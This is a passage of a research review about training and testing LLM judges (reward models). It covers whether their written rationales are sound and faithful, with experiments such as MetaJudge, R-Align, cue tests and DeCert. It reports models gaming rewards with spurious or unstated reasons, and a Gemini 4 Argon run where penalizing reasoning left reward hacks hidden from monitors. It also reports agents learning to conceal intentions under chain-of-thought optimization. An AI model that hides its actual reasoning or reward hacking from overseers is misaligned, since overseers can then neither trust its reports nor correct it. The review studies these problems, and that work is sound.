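| The stated reasons | Large change | Little change | Little change |
| The written scores | Little change | Large change | Little change |
| The responses themselves | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| A private code in the wording | Little change | Little change | Large change |

The answer may be a mixture of these explanations. Edited text may also confuse the scalar model just because it looks unusual, and the written-score test works only for responses after the first, because the first scalar score comes before any written one. Still, large effects from reversed facts and small ones from paraphrases would be good evidence for the interpretation Lee and colleagues favour. Researchers have already run related tests on other judges, but the score gaps alone can't replace such tests.

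Researchers can also swap in a whole rationale. Yuan, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Judging in Latent Space* with LatentGRM, a separate system that reasons in vectors instead of text. For each of 398 comparisons, another model rewrote one criterion in the judge's rubric twice, once changing its meaning to favour a chosen response and once only paraphrasing it. LatentGRM produced vectors under each rubric, and the researchers then replayed those vectors with the original rubric back in the prompt.

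The vectors from the changed criterion raised the log-odds of the chosen response by 2.75 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 16. When the changed criterion was also in the prompt, the increase was 4.58. Vectors from the paraphrased criterion had a much smaller effect. LatentGRM's verdicts therefore depend on its vectors, and the vectors depend more on a criterion's meaning than on its wording.

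The vectors could have this effect because they carry an evaluation of each criterion or because they only record a verdict already reached. The effect grew as Yuan and colleagues replayed more of the sequence, which fits both explanations. The same experiment on LatentRM could distinguish them more easily, because its rationales are text. An experimenter could delete the written scores and every sentence that names a better response, then replay only what the generator wrote about each response's content.

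## MetaJudge and R-Align: right verdicts for wrong reasons

Replaying part of a rationale can show whether a verdict depends on it, but checking whether the reasons are good requires something to compare them with. In February 2026, researchers from Alibaba's Qwen team and from StepFun, another Chinese AI company, published two such comparisons for generative reward models. Both groups found that a judge rewarded only for its verdicts can become more accurate while its reasons get worse.

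### Judges rewarded only for the verdict

By then, outcome-only reinforcement learning was a common way to train judges. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters to compare two responses. The judge wrote its thoughts and then a verdict, and earned a reward of 1 if the verdict was right and 0 otherwise. The 22,000 training comparisons contained no human preferences. For ordinary requests, a language model produced the worse response by answering a distorted version of the request. For mathematics problems, the worse response was one with the wrong answer.

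Nothing the judge writes before the verdict affects the reward. In one variant, the judge first scores both responses. Whitehouse and colleagues interpret these scores as observations of unknown latent variables, but the reward still depends only on the verdict.

Training raised the smaller judge's accuracy on RewardBench from 69.5% to 85.7%, but its verdicts still depended heavily on the order of the responses. On PPE Correctness, swapping the responses changed 36.8% of its verdicts, compared with 44.1% before training. In those cases the order determined the verdict, whatever reasons the judge gave. When Whitehouse and colleagues rewarded the judge only when it was right in both orders, the share of changed verdicts fell to 28.7%.

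*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a similar method, with a reward of +1 or −1 and about 420,000 comparisons. As a control, it includes a judge trained on the same data to give its verdict without a rationale. At 32 billion parameters, writing a rationale raised accuracy from 90.9% to 98.3% in RewardBench's reasoning category, but lowered it from 85.1% to 81.1% on the harder chat comparisons.

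The paper's evidence about the rationales comes from keyword counts and a few sample outputs. The share of the larger judge's rationales containing words associated with self-checking rose from 52.8% before training to 63.3% after. These counts are poor evidence of sound reasoning, because a judge can write "wait" without checking anything.

### Rationale consistency

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built their measure on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which human reviewers explain their preferences. GPT-5 split the explanations for 1,000 comparisons into short, separate points, about four per comparison. It was instructed to keep specific criticisms and drop vague or neutral remarks.

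To take the test, a judge lists its five most important reasons before its verdict. MetaJudge, the evaluation framework, then has another language model compare the two lists. The model gives human point i and the judge's reason j a match score s_ij between 0 and 1. A single broad reason might match several human points, so each reason may count only once. If π is a one-to-one pairing of reasons with points, and |R_h| is the number of human points, rationale consistency is the average over all comparisons of

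(max_π Σ_{(i,j)∈π} s_ij) / |R_h|.

One real comparison resembles the word-limit example. A user asked for ads of up to 100 characters for a product called Tips. The reviewers preferred response B. They noted that A left out the product's name, exceeded the limit and used hashtags, and that B left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 also chose B and found three of these four points, scoring 75%. The smaller o3-mini chose B too, but it praised B for labelling its ads "Under 100 Characters" and for using emoji. It found none of the four points and scored 0%.

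The best of the 19 models that Wang and colleagues tested scored only about 0.4, partly because of how the measure works. A judge that gives five reasons can't match every point on a list of six or seven, and it gets no credit for a good reason that no reviewer mentioned. But the only penalty for a false reason is that it uses up one of the judge's five.

Wang and colleagues call right verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". That term usually refers to a model that pretends to share its developers' aims, but Wang and colleagues' experiments don't show any judge pretending. A judge that praises emoji may have learned that emoji tend to appear in preferred responses.

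### What happened to the reasons

The researchers trained Qwen3 judges by GRPO, rewarding either the verdict alone or the verdict and the reasons together. The table shows the judges' rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 and on a separate set of creative-writing comparisons with different reviewers.

| Reward | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.251 | 0.239 |
| Verdict only | 0.211 | 0.168 |
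| Verdict and reasons | 0.372 | 0.253 |

The verdict rewards of the two runs were nearly identical throughout training, so a developer watching only that curve would have missed the difference.

DeepSeek-R1 also labelled each reason for common flaws. Under the verdict-only reward, the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0%, and remarks about style alone also became more common. Wang and colleagues call this "rationale degeneration". They argue that careful checking adds little reward, so the judge replaces it with simpler cues that predict the label about as well. This fits the word-limit example, where counting words earns barely more reward than the bullet-list remark.

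Some of the decline may come from a change in how the judge states its reasons. The human lists contain only criticisms, so a judge that switches from criticizing B to praising A will match fewer points even if it identifies the same differences. In one example, two responses describe a video-game character. The reviewers complained that B got the name of the setting wrong, formatted its lists inconsistently and left out a section on unique abilities. The judge trained only on verdicts scored zero, although two of its reasons identified real language errors in B and another praised A for including all the required sections.

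But in a second example, the same kind of judge praised a command-line option as correct when the reviewers had marked it wrong. The fall from 0.251 to 0.211 probably reflects both effects.

### Rewarding the verdict and the reasons together

The combined reward is a product:

R = (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0) × AP.

AP stands for average precision, a measure from search engines that favours putting the best results first. If I(k) is 1 when the judge's k-th reason matches a human point and 0 otherwise, and P(k) is the share of the first k reasons that match, then

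AP = Σ_k P(k) I(k) / |R_h|.

Suppose there are four human points. A judge that matches two of them with its first and third reasons gets (1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42. If it matches them with its fourth and fifth reasons instead, it gets (1/4 + 2/5)/4 = 0.16. Extra reasons at the end of the list almost never lower the reward, even if they are false, and training doesn't limit how many the judge can give.

In the word-limit example, suppose the reviewers' only point is that B exceeds the limit, and only the word count matches that point. The average advantages are then as follows.

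| Reward | Counts the words | Bullet-list remark | Praises B's detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | +0.11 | +0.06 | −0.64 |
| Reasons only | +0.80 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Verdict × reasons | +0.76 | −0.19 | −0.19 |

The bullet-list remark now loses probability from the first update instead of gaining it, because the human explanation supplies information that the label lacks.

Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding the reasons alone, and the judge then gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. They report no figures for this, but it happens because the reasons earn the same reward whichever verdict follows. A judge can therefore write the reasons people give and still choose the other response. Multiplying the reward for reasons by the reward for the verdict encourages the judge to produce good reasons and right verdicts together, but it doesn't require the verdict to depend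 on the reasons, so a judge may still learn to write acceptable reasons without using them.

The additional supervision also made the verdicts more accurate. The table gives percent accuracy on RM-Bench and on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons that test knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict only | 83.6 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict × reasons | 86.7 | 79.1 |
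| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict only | 84.9 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict × reasons | 87.1 | 82.0 |

The best Skywork scalar model scores even higher on RM-Bench without writing any reasons, so a judge doesn't need human explanations to be accurate. But these explanations seem to be an efficient source of information when preference data are limited.

Wang and colleagues then used the larger judges to train a language model. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2, the model scored 69.1% when trained with the combined-reward judge and 62.0% when trained with the verdict-only judge. On hard prompts the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

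The trained judge's rationale consistency was 0.121 higher than the untrained judge's on HelpSteer3, but only 0.014 higher on creative writing. The judge may have learned, in part, what HelpSteer3's reviewers tend to mention. Human explanations are also expensive to collect. To get more use out of them, *EnGRICH* (2026) turns critiques into reusable criteria and uses these to reward rationales on comparisons that have only labels.

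### Spurious correctness

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, the StepFun study, grade each rationale as a whole. A grader model reads a reference explanation, picks out the factors that decided the comparison, and accepts the judge's rationale only if it names them. Spurious correctness is the share of right verdicts whose rationales fail this test:

spurious correctness = (right verdicts with a rejected rationale) / (all right verdicts).

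Their main score, fidelity, is the share of all comparisons in which the judge gives the right verdict and its rationale is accepted. It equals accuracy × (1 − spurious correctness). If a judge is right 74.1% of the time and 40.0% of its right verdicts are spurious, its fidelity is 44.5%.

In the paper's illustration, a user is upset about a presentation that went badly. One reply is sympathetic and the other is clinical. The judge prefers the sympathetic reply, but only because its advice comes in a bulleted list.

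Lai and colleagues compared two judges with almost the same accuracy, RRM-32B (the larger model from *Reward Reasoning Model*) and Qwen3-14B (a general-purpose model). All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Spurious, RRM-32B | Spurious, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7 | 74.1 | 59.0 | 40.0 |
| RewardBench 2 | 88.5 | 87.9 | 36.7 | 20.1 |
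| PPE Preference | 65.1 | 65.2 | 62.4 | 36.9 |

They then used each judge to train a copy of Qwen3-8B. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the test results differed. The model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and following instructions, while the average score of the model trained with RRM-32B collapsed. Lai and colleagues suggest that this second model learned to exploit the superficial cues its judge relied on. That is plausible, but the two judges also differ in size, starting model and training data, so spurious reasoning may not have caused the collapse.

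### Training judges with R-Align

R-Align trains a judge by giving it 1 point if its verdict is right and the grader accepts its rationale, and 0 otherwise. The baseline judge gets the point for a right verdict, regardless of its rationale. Both methods use PPO. The table gives results on HelpSteer3 in percent.

| Training | Accuracy, 8B | Spurious, 8B | Accuracy, 14B | Spurious, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
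| None | 72.9 | 45.8 | 74.1 | 40.0 |
| Verdict only | 72.9 | 44.6 | 75.5 | 46.9 |
| R-Align | 73.1 | 34.6 | 76.3 | 29.2 |

Verdict-only training raised spurious correctness by 7 to 9 points on all three benchmarks for the 14-billion-parameter judge, but changed it by only −1.2 to +2.2 points for the 8-billion-parameter judge. Verdict-only training therefore doesn't always make reasons worse, but it doesn't constrain them either, so its effect on them varies from one run to the next.

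Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, trained a judge that lists criteria, decides which response is better on each, and then gives an overall verdict. Outcome-only GRPO raised the accuracy of its verdicts on HelpSteer3 from 72.8% to 74.9%, but the agreement between its criteria and those of human reviewers fell from 30.2% to 27.4%. On the criteria that matched, the accuracy of its decisions fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

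### Does spurious correctness predict bad rewards?

Lai and colleagues used their judges to train more copies of Qwen3-8B, then compared the trained models' average scores with the judges' benchmark results. Fidelity correlated with those scores far more strongly than accuracy. Much of this difference comes from RRM-32B, the judge with ordinary accuracy, very low fidelity and a collapsed policy. The last two columns show the correlations without it, calculated from the published scores of the other six judges.

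| Benchmark | Accuracy, as published | Fidelity, as published | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE Preference | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

Fidelity still predicts better on all three, but six judges are too few to settle the matter.

For the 14-billion-parameter judges, verdict-only training raised spurious correctness a lot, yet the language model trained with the resulting judge averaged 59.4%, slightly above the 59.1% of the model trained with the original judge. The model trained with the R-Align judge averaged 61.7%. So there is decent evidence that R-Align makes a better reward, but much weaker evidence that more spurious correctness makes a worse one.

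### Who writes the reference?

Both measures depend on their reference reasons, and most of the references in R-Align come from Gemini 3 Pro. For RewardBench 2, PPE Preference and most of the training data, Gemini received the label showing which response had won and generated reasons for it, so these references are a guide's rationales, written to fit a known label. If the responses didn't differ in any important way, Gemini was instructed to justify the label by minor factors such as tone or formatting. A remark about bullet lists could therefore become the reference, and a judge that repeated it would count as sound.

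The HelpSteer3 references have a better basis. There, Gemini combined the comments of three human reviewers and had to treat their findings as true.

Gemini 3 Pro also grades the rationales in all the benchmark tests, and as a judge it has the lowest rate of spurious correctness on all three benchmarks. On PPE Preference, 1.6% of its right verdicts were spurious, compared with 36.9% for Qwen3-14B, although Gemini was less accurate (62.7% against 65.2%). Its low rate may reflect good reasoning, but Gemini also wrote the references, so it is likely to give the same reasons when judging and to recognize them when grading.

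*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that a test becomes circular when the same family of judges supplies both the training reward and the final evaluation. Lai and colleagues avoid part of this problem by using a different grader, GPT-OSS-120B, during training. But Gemini wrote or compiled the references for both training and testing, so a judge could improve by learning to argue like Gemini. Wang and colleagues also changed graders between training and testing, and their references come from people.

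Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a comparison may have several valid explanations and that strict matching could reject some of them. They reply that strong models rarely fail the test. The thinking version of GPT-5, for example, had a spurious rate of 11.7% on HelpSteer3. They take this agreement as a sign that the reasons behind good preference data are fairly objective.

Agreement among models is weak support for that conclusion. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 model judges with human raters on texts in eight languages. On subjective criteria, the models agreed with one another as much as people did, but they agreed with people only 58–66% as much as people agreed with one another. Most of that gap closed on the one criterion with a verifiable answer. Agreement among models is therefore better evidence on verifiable criteria, such as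 a word limit, than on subjective ones, such as tone. MetaJudge's results also suggest that models judge differently from people, since even the best models recovered only about 40% of the points that HelpSteer3's reviewers made. However, MetaJudge is a stricter test than R-Align because it counts every point, while R-Align asks only for the decisive factors.

### Checking the graders

Lai and colleagues also compared the grader's decisions with those of human annotators on 53 rationales. Qwen3-14B had written these for HelpSteer3 comparisons it had judged correctly. Gemini's decisions had an F1 score of 0.904 against the annotators'. F1 combines the share of acceptances that were right with the share of acceptable rationales that the grader accepted. If 60% of the rationales were acceptable, a grader that accepted every rationale would score 0.75. The annotators used the same references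 as Gemini, so the check tests how well Gemini compared rationales with the references, but not whether the references were good. It also leaves out the two benchmarks whose references Gemini wrote from the label alone.

A similar grader did better in a larger check. In *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026), trained raters decided in 300 cases whether a judge's reason agreed with a person's, and the grader matched the raters' decisions 98.6% of the time. But in all 300 cases the judge and the person had both rejected the text under review, and the task was narrower than general preference.

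Wang and colleagues offer different evidence for MetaJudge. They inspected 93 of GPT-5's lists and found that the lists reflected the reviewers' comments. Using DeepSeek-R1 to do the matching instead barely changed the scores (R² = 0.983). Model rankings were also similar on the creative-writing set (correlation 0.85). These results show that the measure is stable, but not that people would make the same matches.

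The lists can also lose good points. When a user asserted that "Geoffrey Hurd" had admitted to being hypnotized by Margaret Thatcher, one reviewer pointed out that Hurd's first name was Douglas. GPT-5 dropped this remark as extraneous when compiling the list. Later, as a judge, GPT-5 also mentioned Douglas Hurd and got no credit for it.

A deeper limitation is that human explanations, like a judge's, may be justifications written after the fact. A reviewer may prefer a response at first glance and only then look for errors in the other. Wang and colleagues reply that asking reviewers for reasons makes them examine the responses more carefully. That would improve the reasons without showing that they produced the preference. This hardly matters for soundness, because exceeding a word limit counts against B no matter when the reviewer noticed it. But a judge can match human reasons perfectly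 without deciding as people do.

### Checking reasons without a reference

Chen and colleagues reduce the dependence on reference explanations by checking each criterion separately. Their method, STEP-GRM, trains a second model, the probe, to compare two responses on a single criterion. The probe never sees the judge's overall verdict and stays frozen while the judge trains. The judge is rewarded for the share of its decisions on individual criteria that agree with the probe's, in addition to the usual reward for the right verdict. If the judge marks one response as better on every criterion because it prefers that response overall, it loses reward wherever the probe disagrees.

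This raised the accuracy of the criterion-level decisions from 54.3% under outcome-only training to 65.8%. But the probe doesn't measure whether a criterion matters. If the judge in the word-limit example chooses "tidiness of the list" as its criterion and marks A as better, the probe will give the same result. STEP-GRM therefore also needs reference criteria during training. Without them, the agreement between the judge's criteria and the reviewers' fell from 35.3% to 28.8%.

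Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, dispense with reference explanations entirely. They argue that a rationale can differ from a reference and still be valid, or resemble one and rest on false claims. Their method, DeCert, scores three properties from 0 to 1 and takes the cube root of the product, so a high score on one can't make up for a very low score on another:

- Soundness is whether the evidence supports each claim and each conclusion follows from its premises.
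- Coverage is whether the rationale addresses the important differences, which a separate model lists without seeing the rationale or its verdict.
- Decision support is how strongly the verified claims favour the verdict if everything the rationale leaves open goes the other way.

For general requests, DeCert weights correctness and following instructions at 0.30 each, completeness at 0.25 and clarity at 0.15. If the bullet-list remark shows only that A is clearer, the worst-case balance is 0.15 − 0.85 = −0.70, which becomes a decision-support score of 0.15 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A word count scores 0.30 if it shows only that A follows the instructions better, and 0.65 if it also shows that the responses are otherwise equal. The bullet-list remark would also score lower on coverage, provided the separate model identifies the word limit.

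Checking that a rationale supports its verdict would not be enough on its own, because bad verdicts can have coherent rationales. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) reports that when judges disagreed with human labels, 65.8% of their rationales still implied the judge's verdict.

DeCert first trains the judge on the highest-scoring sampled judgements, then on pairs of judgements. Some pairs contrast a right verdict with a wrong one. In others both verdicts are right, and the judge learns to prefer the better justification, which outcome-only training can't teach. This training raised average precision on MetaJudge's HelpSteer3 comparisons from 0.206 to 0.262. Because DeCert never used human explanations, this is good evidence that the gain isn't just imitation of the reviewers' style.

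Sun and colleagues also retested the 8-billion-parameter R-Align judge. Reversing the order of the responses changed 27.8% of its verdicts on HelpSteer3, compared with 32.1% for the Qwen3-8B model it started from and 18.6% for a DeCert judge built on the same model. R-Align had made the judge's stated reasons considerably sounder, but more than a quarter of its verdicts still depended on response order, which those reasons are unlikely to mention.

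## Cue tests and Gemini 4 Argon: whether written reasoning reports the decision

A judge's reasons may leave out influences other than response order. Researchers use two main tests to check whether reasons are faithful. In a cue test, they change something irrelevant, such as a label saying who wrote a response, then check whether the verdict changes and whether the rationale mentions that influence. In an edit test, they change the rationale and check whether the verdict changes to match.

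Both tests date from 2023. Turpin and colleagues showed that a biasing cue in the prompt can change a model's answer without being mentioned in its written reasoning. Lanham and colleagues cut short or corrupted the written reasoning and measured whether the answer changed.

### Labels that move verdicts

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, ran cue tests on two judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each judge compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. The researchers attached invented labels to the texts, such as a date of 2025 on one answer and 1950 on the other, and then swapped them. On the factual questions, GPT-4o picked the first answer 72% of the time when it had the newer date and 42% when it had the older one. Neither judge mentioned the labels in its reasons, which cited qualities such as clarity and completeness.

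*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, tested six judges on six kinds of label. The table gives the date-label results for five of the judges. Shifts are in percentage points, and "mentioned" is the percentage of reasons that refer to the date.

| Judge | Shift, factual questions | Mentioned | Shift, stories | Mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
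| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46 | 31 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57 | 29 | 5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0 | 14 | 0 |

The sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, shifted by 71 points on the stories and never mentioned the dates. Labels calling the writers educated or uneducated also had large effects, while labels giving their gender had almost none. Averaged over all labels and judges, the shift was about 18 points on factual questions, where the judges mentioned the labels in 10% of their reasons, and about 23 points on stories, where they mentioned them in 2%.

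Mentioning a label is different from being influenced by it. On factual questions, Gemma mentioned the writers' ethnicity in 25% of its reasons and Qwen in 46%, but Gemma's verdicts shifted by 0 points and Qwen's by −3. These are net shifts, in which opposite changes cancel out, so even a shift of zero doesn't prove that the label had no effect.

The output format also limits what these results show about reward models. The judges had to give their choice before their reason, so the reason could not have shaped the choice. A generative reward model usually writes its rationale first, so the rationale may affect the verdict.

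*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects more broadly that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. For example, a date label might make a judge lean towards response A before a real difference in clarity decides the verdict. A rationale that mentions only clarity would be incomplete, but clarity did affect the verdict. Cue tests can therefore catch omissions without showing that the stated reasons had no influence. The number of omissions found also depends on the grader. In the paper's comparison of automatic graders with human annotations, GPT-4o was right in 80% of the cases where it reported that a model had acknowledged a hint, while a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, was right in only 36%.

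### Fixing the evidence before the score

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) put the cue in the text being judged. The judges were five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Zephyr families. In most trials, a judge compared two paraphrases of the same summary, so it had no good reason to prefer either. The researchers then padded one summary with redundant text or rewrote it in a more confident tone without changing the facts.

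They compared three ways of asking for a verdict:

- The direct prompt asks for a verdict and a short explanation.
- The criteria prompt also tells the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency.
- Proof-Before-Preference first asks for notes on each criterion, with supporting quotations but no scores or verdict. The judge can't revise these notes, and must base its scores and then its verdict on them alone.

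The table shows the range across the five judges. The shift is the increase in how often a judge picked the altered summary. An explanation echoes the cue if, for example, the judge praises padding as detail or a confident tone as precision.

| Measure | Direct | Criteria | Proof-Before-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the padded summary (points) | 4–11 | 9–14 | 0–2 |
| Explanations echoing the padding (%) | 30–55 | 48–70 | 15–26 |
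| Shift towards the confident summary (points) | 4–11 | 8–14 | 0–2 |
| Explanations echoing the confidence (%) | 48–67 | 50–70 | 18–26 |

Listing criteria made the judges more susceptible to both cues. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that a confident tone earns extra credit on criteria such as fluency. Reward models often use lists of criteria to make their reasons more disciplined, but this result suggests that a list can also give a superficial cue more ways to raise the score.

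Fixing the evidence first nearly eliminated the shifts, perhaps partly because the judges called more ties. With no cues present, they called 82–94% of equivalent pairs a tie under Proof-Before-Preference and almost none under the direct prompt. But ties can't explain everything, because the criteria prompt produced 71–84% ties and the largest shifts. The order of writing may also matter, since the direct and criteria prompts, as printed, ask for the verdict before the explanation, and only Proof-Before-Preference requires the evidence first.

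The judges also changed fewer verdicts under Proof-Before-Preference. When the researchers showed them false labels and then revealed the true ones, the judges changed 5–22% of their verdicts, compared with 76–85% under the direct prompt. These are small models judging summaries, and the results have no confidence intervals, but the differences are large and appear in all five models.

With this method, the judge in the word-limit example would record the length of each response before naming a winner. That would make it harder to invent a reason afterwards, but the judge might already have decided when it chose what to record.

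### Interventions on the reasoning

A model's answer may be settled before it writes any reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) shows that a simple classifier can predict the final answer from the model's internal state before the reasoning begins. Shifting that state along the direction the classifier found changed the model's answer, and the model then often wrote reasons to match the new answer. Some of these reasons relied on false premises, some didn't support the conclusion, and many had both faults. The paper tested models that were answering questions, but a model that compares two responses could also settle on its verdict before it writes its reasoning.

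No one seems to have run a true edit test on reward models that reason in text. In the closest experiment, Yuan and colleagues replayed vectors that a judge had produced under a different rubric. This shifted the judge's verdicts, but the vectors can't be read as reasons. Other experiments make smaller changes or change something related to the reasoning.

One option is to delete the rationale, as *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) did when it measured whether a judge's separate scores for two answers agreed with its direct comparison of them. Without a rationale, most judges became less consistent on easy comparisons. On hard ones, weaker models such as Qwen3-30B became much less consistent, but a few of the strongest, including DeepSeek-V3, stayed about the same or improved slightly. Writing a rationale therefore affects many verdicts, but this doesn't show that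 the stated reasons are responsible, since the extra computation could help whatever the text says.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how a model's written rationale affects what it does after its verdict. Fifteen models each picked the better of two responses and explained why. The experimenter then calmly thanked them for choosing the other one and asked them to elaborate. Nine models almost always objected, while the other six accepted the false statement in 4% to 33% of cases. When the first turn contained the choice without reasons, four of the fifteen models accepted the false statement significantly more often. For DeepSeek-R1, the rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. For those four models, the written reasons served partly as a record of the choice, which is different from having produced it.

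Researchers can also edit the responses instead of the reasons. *RewardExplainer* (2026) evaluates explanations of a reward model's scores by adding the behaviour an explanation names to the lower-scoring response, removing it from the higher-scoring one, and scoring both again. If A's tidier list explains its higher score in the word-limit example, giving B a tidy list should raise B's score, and making A's list messy should lower A's. The method works even for a scalar model that produces no text. Applied to a judge's own rationale, it could show whether the features the judge cites affect its decision, though an edit can easily change other features too, such as length.

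### The Gemini 4 Argon training run

The evidence so far concerns models that researchers tested without changing how they were trained. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which Google published in October 2026, describes a training run that changed how openly a model wrote about its decisions. In that run, a penalty for reward hacking accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. The model was solving tasks rather than judging responses, so the result bears on reward models only by analogy.

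The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the course of training:

- words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning
- features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions
- the share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

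If the features in the solutions are a good guide to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, with silent ones rising from about 11 to 46 and open ones falling from about 89 to 80. Someone who tracked only the vocabulary would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half. The vocabulary fell much more than the open hacks did, perhaps because the model discussed each hack more briefly or stopped writing about hacks it considered but didn't carry out.

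In a comparable run where the training signal had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is decent evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but weaker evidence that it caused the extra hacking, because reinforcement learning can increase hacking on its own when hacks earn reward. Google analysed an existing small run that was not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger runs.

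*CoT Monitoring* reports a similar problem from an earlier experiment at OpenAI. A second model read an agent's reasoning, and its assessment was included in the agent's reward. Light optimization could make agents more capable and better aligned, but with enough optimization they learned to hide their intentions.

### The case for leaving rationales unscored

Others besides Dragan and Popa's colleagues at Google have concluded that developers should avoid penalizing written reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call the ability to monitor reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues for a stricter rule in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. He says developers should train only on a model's final output,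 because its reasoning is how they find out that something has gone wrong.

By contrast, people who train judges have a reason to reward the reasoning itself. Wang and colleagues, in their work on natural language feedback, call it a misconception that rewarding correct verdicts teaches a judge to identify the right causes. The MetaJudge and R-Align experiments support this view. Training on verdicts alone sometimes made the judge's reasons worse, and rewarding good reasons improved them.

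Much of this disagreement comes from the two sides caring about different properties. MetaJudge and R-Align measure soundness, while the case for leaving reasoning unscored depends on faithfulness. A judge that picks A for its tidy bullets and cites them has given a poor reason but reported it accurately, so its developer can spot the problem and fix the training data. If training teaches the judge to write about the word limit while it still decides by the bullets, soundness improves, but the developer can no longer see the problem in the written reasoning.

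Leaving a rationale unscored doesn't make it faithful, though. In Google's run, 11.2% of hacks were already silent at the beginning.

### Penalizing a mention and rewarding a reason

A model can satisfy a penalty for mentioning shortcuts, or a reward for matching human reasons, by changing only its written reasoning. Suppose a judge is given many comparisons that involve a word limit, and in 95% of them the response within the limit also has the tidier list. The label always favours the response within the limit, and human reviewers give the limit as their only reason. The table shows the average reward for three invented judges.

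| What decides the verdict | What the judge writes about | Verdict-only reward | Verdict × reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy list | Tidy list | 0.95 | 0 |
| Tidy list | Word limit | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Word limit | Word limit | 1 | 1 |

Under the combined reward, the first judge can gain 0.95 by changing what it writes and only another 0.05 by changing how it decides. MetaJudge's reward also discourages partial honesty. A judge that lists the tidy bullets first and the word limit second gets half as much reward for its stated reasons as it would by listing the word limit first.

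But the judge that earns the most reward in this table is the one that counts the words and reports doing so. In Google's run, the incentives probably favoured hiding the shortcut. Suppose a shortcut always earns 1 point, an honest attempt succeeds 60% of the time, and mentioning a shortcut loses half a point. An admitted shortcut then earns 0.5, an honest attempt averages 0.6, and a hidden shortcut earns 1. The penalty makes an honest attempt score higher than an admitted shortcut, but a hidden shortcut still scores highest. The most important factor is whether the behaviour the developer wants also earns the highest reward for the outcome.

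For judges, this depends on the labels. If people tend to choose tidy lists even when those lists break the limit, and cite the limit whenever it supports their choice, the judge that earns the highest reward will decide by tidiness but write about the limit. The combined reward would then encourage the same kind of concealment as Google's penalty.

Leaving something out is also easier than writing a sound reason. A judge has to work out the word count to report it correctly, and if it writes the count before its verdict, the count can influence the verdict. The combined reward made MetaJudge's verdicts more accurate on separate benchmarks, so it changed more than the wording of the reasons. But accuracy doesn't show how often the verdicts depended on the new reasons.

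### Human reasons and automatic graders

A reward for matching human reasons is also only as good as those reasons. Wu asked 50 people to choose between AI responses and justify their choices. In four trials per person, the justification page showed the rejected response as the chosen one. Participants missed 91% of these swaps. One participant chose between two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected one as "specific and accurate", although it contained factual errors.

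Participants could not see both responses when they wrote their justifications, so the experiment probably exaggerates how often reviewers defend the wrong choice in ordinary work. Some justifications also fitted the original choice, even though the person had not reported the swap. Still, people wrote fluent reasons for preferences they never had, which supports the worry that reviewers sometimes come up with their reasons after choosing.

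Most methods also need a model to grade the rationales, and graders make mistakes that a judge could learn to exploit. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) took 450 mathematical solutions in which people had approved every step and replaced one step in each with a plausible but illogical one. Three models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini) reported an error in 88–94% of the altered solutions but identified the altered step in only 56–68%. They also reported errors in 40–55% of the original solutions.

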